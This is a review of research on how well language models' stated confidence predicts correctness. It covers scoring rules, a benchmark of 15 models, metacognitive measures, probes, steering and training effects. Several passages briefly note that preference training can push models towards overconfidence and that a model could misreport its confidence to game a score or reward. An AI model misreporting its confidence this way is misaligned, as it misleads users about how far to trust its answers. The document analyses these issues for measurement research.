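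A wrong answer at 99% adds 0.98 to the Brier total and one at 99.9% adds 0.998, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them. The logarithmic score adds 4.6 and 6.9. This larger difference may be appropriate where a false claim of near-certainty is very harmful. But the researcher has to replace 100% with a lower number, as in the log-odds test for weak calibration. D scores 0.58 if the replacement is 99% and 0.80 if it is 99.9%. The Brier score doesn't need this arbitrary choice, and is usually more practical for stated confidence.

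### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score as the main measure for Confidence Bench, their comparison of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that models couldn't train on them. There were 50 of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
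- calculations with several steps
- particular words from well-known books
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Each model answered every question in three runs. The prompt asked for a letter and a whole-number probability, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. One human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and exactly one minute for each.

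The last column of the table is a *skill score*, $1 - B/[\bar y(1-\bar y)]$, calculated for this report from the paper's published averages. It is 0 if the stated confidences do exactly as well as stating the model's overall accuracy every time, and 1 if they are perfect.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.44 |
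| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.22 |
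| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | −0.48 |

The two leading models tie on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was more informative. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but had the lowest ECE and the highest skill score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score, although GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower ECE.

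Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of situations. The models in Confidence Bench answered the same questions, but each judged whether its own answers were right, and those answers differed. A more accurate model has an easier set of answers to judge, which gives it an advantage in the Brier score. Skill scores reduce this problem, but Gneiting and Raftery note that they are generally not proper, which means a model may be able to improve its score by misreporting its confidence. For the Brier skill score, the possible gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

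A model that always states its own accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but it can still have a worse Brier score than someone who guesses. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of $0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$, and the calibrated model will score worse than this if its accuracy is between 25% and 75%. A score worse than 0.1875 is therefore not enough to show poor calibration, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues take it as a sign of this in five of the 15 models. One of the five, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.191, which is better than the 0.220 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy of 67.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a much clearer failure, since it scored 0.367 and would have scored 0.247 by always stating its accuracy.

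Flash-Lite's stated confidence was either about 25% or between 80% and 100% in nearly all its replies, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the words from books. The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where their stated confidence tended to be 25% but they were right more often than that. The paper also reports that more reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one. The score at the high setting was 0.121, not clearly different from the standard setting's.

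The standard deviations in the paper, such as 0.006 for Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, describe only variation between runs. They don't include the uncertainty from using only 200 questions. Because of that, and because there was only one volunteer, the 0.002 gap between the volunteer and the two leading models doesn't establish whether the volunteer or the models did better.

### Bias, sensitivity and accuracy

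Psychologists who study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking, have long separated the same qualities. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define *metacognitive bias* as the tendency to give high confidence, all else being equal. One of its simplest measures is average confidence. *Metacognitive sensitivity*, which AUROC measures, is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. If two models are equally accurate on the same questions, a difference in their mean confidence is a difference in bias and doesn't show whether they differ in sensitivity.

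Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and states 90% confidence for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but the 80% confidence in wrong answers raises the Brier score to 0.262, slightly worse than the 0.24 from stating 60% every time. In Murphy's formula, resolution depends on the accuracy at each confidence level and not on the numbers stated. The person's resolution is therefore already at its maximum of 0.24, although Fleming and Lau suggest that more varied ratings would improve it further.

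Sensitivity also depends on how well someone does the task. A person who guesses on every two-choice question can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Even a person who uses the available evidence perfectly has a higher AUROC on an easier task. In the standard model of such tasks, that person's AUROC is about 0.66 when 69% of the choices are right and about 0.80 when 84% are right. A more accurate model can therefore have a higher AUROC without being any better at judging its own answers.

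Fleming and Lau recommend comparing two quantities to adjust for this. The first, $d'$, measures how well a person can tell the two alternatives apart, in standard deviations. The second, meta-$d'$, is the $d'$ that an ideal person would need for their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as was observed. The ratio meta-$d'/d'$ is *metacognitive efficiency*. A ratio of 0.7 means that the person loses 30% of the evidence available for the choice when rating their confidence. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* also recommends the ratio, because differences in task performance can create false correlations between people's sensitivity on different tasks.

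Dai and Wang's comparison of confidence scales uses a measure they call meta-d′, but its formula is that of a simpler measure, type 2 $d'$. Fleming and Lau advise against type 2 $d'$ because it makes a usually false assumption about how confidence is distributed, and simulations show that it can change with bias. Some of the differences between the scales may therefore come from how often the models used the highest numbers.

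Efficiency is hard to calculate for most factual tests of language models, because the method is designed for two-choice questions of roughly constant difficulty, while factual tests often have open questions that range from easy to nearly impossible. Varied difficulty can also raise AUROC by itself. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, confidence that depended only on the question had an AUROC of 0.83. It is simpler to compare models that have similar accuracy on the same questions, and to calculate AUROC separately for easy and hard ones.

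## Whether the number reflects what the model has represented

A stated confidence can predict correctness without reflecting how the model arrived at its answer, for example if it depends only on the topic of the question. Conversely, a model's percentage could match how strongly it favours an answer that is wrong, such as a common misconception.

Calibration and AUROC test whether the number predicts correctness. Researchers separately ask whether the number also reflects an internal state that guides the model's answers and decisions, a property they call *faithfulness*.

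One view is that the number is mostly learned phrasing, because models repeat a few round numbers and small changes in the request can change the number a great deal. Another is that it carries usable information, because it usually ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance. A further result from Kim and Kang partly supports both views. On questions a model had got wrong, it stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, although the prompt didn't identify who wrote either. A stock phrase for the topic wouldn't produce that difference. But the models were also about as confident in their own wrong answers as in the correct answers.

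### Agreement with token confidence

A model's token probabilities determine what it writes, but they are difficult to use as a standard for its stated confidence because the same answer's token probabilities change with the prompt.

Kim and Kang measured how much this matters with five open models and four datasets, which makes 20 combinations. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, their token confidence is the geometric mean,

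$$\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

If "Thomas" has a probability of 0.50 and "Jefferson" then has 0.98, the token confidence is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Measure | Text before the answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Prompt asking for a guess and its probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence | Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.309 | 0.568 |
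| Token confidence | Question in the user's message, "Answer:" in the model's | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence | Prompt asking for a guess and its probability | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence barely changes between the bare question and the full prompt, because large changes in opposite directions cancel. Switching to the full prompt changed the ECE difference between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, ignoring direction, compared with an average difference of 0.304 with the bare question. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which of the two was better calibrated.

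The reversals occurred because mean token confidence was much lower after the bare question (15%) than after the full prompt (73%). The higher figure was usually closer to the model's accuracy when the model got more than half of the questions right, and never closer when it got fewer than half right.

The prompt text also changed how token confidence ranked the answers, not just its scale. AUROC was higher with the full prompt in all 20 combinations. Most of this improvement came from the instruction to give a short guess, even when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence. Saying that token probabilities came from a prompt that didn't mention confidence is therefore not enough to describe a method.

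Token confidence and stated confidence both have to be compared with correctness labels, because neither can serve as the standard for the other. Token confidence is the probability of a particular string after a particular text, and stated confidence varies with the request and with whether the answer is presented as the model's or the user's. If the two disagree, either could be wrong, and even if they agree, they might disagree under another prompt. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral and recommend choosing one that matches the intended use. For a model that scores its own answer before giving it, that is the prompt that produced the answer.

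The problem is smaller for multiple-choice questions. When the models saw the options and replied with a letter, the AUROC difference changed by only 0.043 on average and never reversed. For any comparison of the two signals, the paper's checklist asks researchers to report:

- the prompt and the randomness settings that produced the answer
- confirmation that the token confidence and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer
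- the full text before the answer when they read the token probabilities, including where the answer starts
- the way they combined the probabilities of several tokens
- the marking rule and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE
- the method for calculating ECE, with its groups
- margins of error for the difference, naming a better signal only where the interval excludes zero
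- the source and exact wording of any answer that they supplied.

Another possible standard is how much a model's sampled replies agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used it to study phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages. For each phrase, they averaged how often the model's other sampled replies contradicted the sentences containing it. This method interprets a phrase by how the model uses it, even if people use it differently.

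The phrases did not keep stable meanings across 13 models and 11 datasets. For GPT-5, a phrase's average agreement on one set of questions differed from the agreement behind individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Most models ranked the phrases similarly across datasets, but much of that similarity came from sentences with no hedge. Excluding those sentences lowered the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27.

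### Coherence across rival answers

A person has only one year of birth, so if a model gives 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990, the two numbers can't both be probabilities from one consistent set of beliefs. This test requires a list of answers that exclude each other, but it doesn't require labels showing which answer is correct.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, built a correction on this idea, called DINCO. The model answers a question and produces several rival answers, then rates each one in a separate request. Separate requests are important because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. If $c_0$ is the confidence in the main answer and $c_j$ the confidence in rival $j$, the corrected confidence is

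$$\frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\bigr)}$$

The weight $w_j$ is low if rival $j$ repeats another candidate or doesn't contradict the main answer. If all the weights are 1 and the total is above 100%, the correction is the same as rescaling the options of a multiple-choice question. If the total is below 100%, the confidence stays the same. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with sample agreement.

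In a first test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with Qwen3-8B, the total was often above 1, and both its mean and its median were higher when the model's answer was wrong. Many wrong answers had totals near zero, though, so a high total is only a partial warning. These are the results for the same model and dataset:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.817 |
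| The same, divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 |
| Sample agreement | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 |

The confidence here is P(True), but Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested written percentages on SimpleQA with GPT-4.1. In that test, DINCO had a lower ECE than sample agreement (0.161 against 0.220) but a much worse AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). So for written percentages, the correction improved the general level of confidence more than it helped to find errors.

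The method needs the weights. Without them, dividing by the total raised the ECE in the table from 0.240 to 0.358, because "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" counted as competing answers.

A model that gives incoherent numbers is not necessarily irrational. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that each request mentions a different claim, and the model may treat the mention as evidence for that claim. But the number then partly reflects the researcher's question. Coherent numbers can also be inaccurate, since a model can give 95% to a wrong answer and 5% to all the others combined.

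The study also compared the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to write with the one it rated highest out of ten candidates. They matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions, so the process that chose the answer and the process that rated it selected different candidates on the other 408.

### Confidence and later decisions

If stated confidence reflects a state that guides behaviour, it should predict what the model does next. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model first answered a question and, in a separate request, rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The earlier requests didn't mention this choice.

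Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for the same stated confidences. One measured how well they separated answers the model later gave from answers it withheld, and the other measured how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The first was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format. For token confidence in the non-reasoning models, the average difference was 0.015.

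That difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence tracks anything besides correctness. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and 40% for another 40 answers, of which 16 are right. This model is perfectly calibrated, but if it withholds every answer below 50%, its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because luck affects whether an answer is right but not whether the model withholds it.

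Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict, and tested the remainder. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict neither the decision nor correctness. In the non-reasoning models, it still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for confidence given as one of ten labelled levels. The median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

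This argument assumes that token confidence is a good measure of the evidence for an answer. Kim and Kang's results make that doubtful for open questions, but less so here, because these models chose among lettered options. The assumption is less safe for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token confidence did in four of the seven reasoning-model cases where both were available.

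Kumaran claims that stated confidence is a better indicator of whether the model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is true, though it may still carry some information about truth. A high number can therefore accurately reflect what the model has represented and still be a poor guide to correctness.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked how a model's confidence changed during a conversation. After the model answered a short question, the user asked again, agreed, objected with a wrong answer, or objected with the right one. Tran measured four signals before and after the user's reply: stated confidence, token confidence, P(True) and a *linear probe*. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each layer). The researcher fits the weights, here to predict whether the first answer was right.

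The table shows the changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy before the second message was 59.5%.

| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token confidence | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Names a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
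| Names the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user named the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points while stated confidence fell by 15. The four signals can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence if the same message moves them in different directions.

Which signal looks best can even depend on the turn at which confidence is measured. Before the user named a wrong answer, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.852 and stated confidence had 0.564. Afterwards, token confidence had 0.630 and stated confidence had 0.729. The ECE of stated confidence also fell, from 0.497 to 0.375, but the model was hardly better calibrated. Its mean stated confidence dropped from 28% to 10% while its accuracy dropped from 59% to 44%, so it was more than 30 points underconfident both times.

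Tran also looked at 81 errors that the model had repeated when asked again. When given the option, the model abstained on 94% of these, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. Abstaining was thus a weak sign that the answer was wrong.

Most of these results are exploratory, and Tran's two original hypotheses failed. Stated confidence fell after all four messages on each of the six Qwen2.5-7B datasets, but no other model family showed this pattern. The signals also disagreed in other models, though in different ways.

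### Signals in the model's activations

Asking a model for its confidence is similar enough to letting it choose whether to answer that a habit of phrasing might link its responses to the two. Researchers can check this using the model's activations, which they can read before it receives the second request.

In Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, Kumaran read the activations immediately after the answer. A probe predicted the model's later decision to give or withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared with the answer. Kumaran then changed the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence but not with token confidence, a technique called *steering*. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. This could happen even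 if the written number doesn't cause the decision, as long as both depend on the same internal state.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that stated confidence is more than phrasing in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence answer to another question. Stated confidence fell, although the second question and its answer were unchanged. Inserting activations from another high-confidence answer did not have this effect. Other experiments indicated that the model gathers information from the answer's tokens, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when writing its confidence. The stored information also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

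Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, are more sceptical that the written number reflects what the model has represented. They studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the second up to 85%.

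Miao and Ungar then compared the directions of the two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but doesn't use it when generating a confidence number.

Perpendicular directions don't prove that two probes capture different information. Suppose one probe uses only the first of two activations and the other uses only the second. Their directions are perpendicular, but if the two activations always rise and fall together, the probes' predictions will agree perfectly. Researchers should therefore also compare the predictions directly. The accuracy probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because researchers fit the probe with answers marked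 correct or incorrect.

In a second comparison, based on the average activations for high and low values, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 were both better calibrated when they gave the answer and the number together, so this drop may not mean that separate requests are better. The cases also differ, because Miao and Ungar's confidence-only prompt gave the model no answer to rate.

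Their correction reads the accuracy probe in one run, then steers the stated number towards the probe's value in a second run. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the model's activations, so users of closed models can't apply it.

A probe can also stop tracking correctness. When a user in Tran's study asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the probe's value rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong, and by 0.32 on questions not used to fit the probe. The probe seemed to track whichever answer the model kept. Llama-3-8B showed the same rise on questions not used for fitting, but the result did not replicate on the four other models.

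### How training moves the number

Steering can change a model's stated confidence a lot without changing what the model knows. In Miao and Ungar's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's mean stated confidence on MMLU was 48.5% without steering, 18.9% with strong steering in one direction and 88.3% with strong steering in the other. Training can have a similar but lasting effect.

In human-preference training, raters compare replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose two replies both wrongly name John Adams as the third president, one with 60% confidence and the other with 95%. If raters can't check the answer and prefer the more confident reply, the model will learn to state higher numbers without learning who the third president was.

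Miao and Ungar, citing earlier work, attribute part of the overconfidence in chat models to training on human preferences. Their own figures fit that explanation. Without steering, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B stated a mean confidence of 88%, while means for the base version, which was trained only to predict text, ranged from 19% to 52%. But chat models also learn from example conversations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the base version's unsteered mean on MMLU varies from 18.7% to 48.5% between the paper's tables.

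Training can also bring out information that the model already has. When Cacioli trained the small Gemma model to state 5% or 95%, the AUROC of its written confidence rose to 0.774. A probe of the model's activations had reached 0.805 before the training. When Cacioli shuffled the target confidences among the training questions, the AUROC of the written confidence was only 0.501, so practice at writing percentages doesn't explain the gain.

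The choice of training examples decided whether this worked. The version Cacioli planned in advance trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model had almost no examples from which to learn when to state a low number. The successful version also changed the model's answers, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA but rose from 54% to 77% on MMLU. The training therefore did more than improve how the model reported what it already knew.

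Reinforcement learning can score the confidence directly. Take a reward that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$\text{reward} = y - (c-y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score, the best choice is to state $c = p$, which here earns $p^2$. The first term of the reward is necessary because without it, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

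Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states 95% confidence. Its expected reward is 0.24. Stating 60% every time would raise this to 0.36, even if the model learned nothing new and couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If its chance of being right is 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, stating those two numbers would raise the reward to 0.45. The reward therefore favours discrimination as well as a better average, provided the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. But a model could earn the full 0.45 just by learning which topics are hard, so the reward doesn't require the stated number to come from the state that guides the model's decisions.
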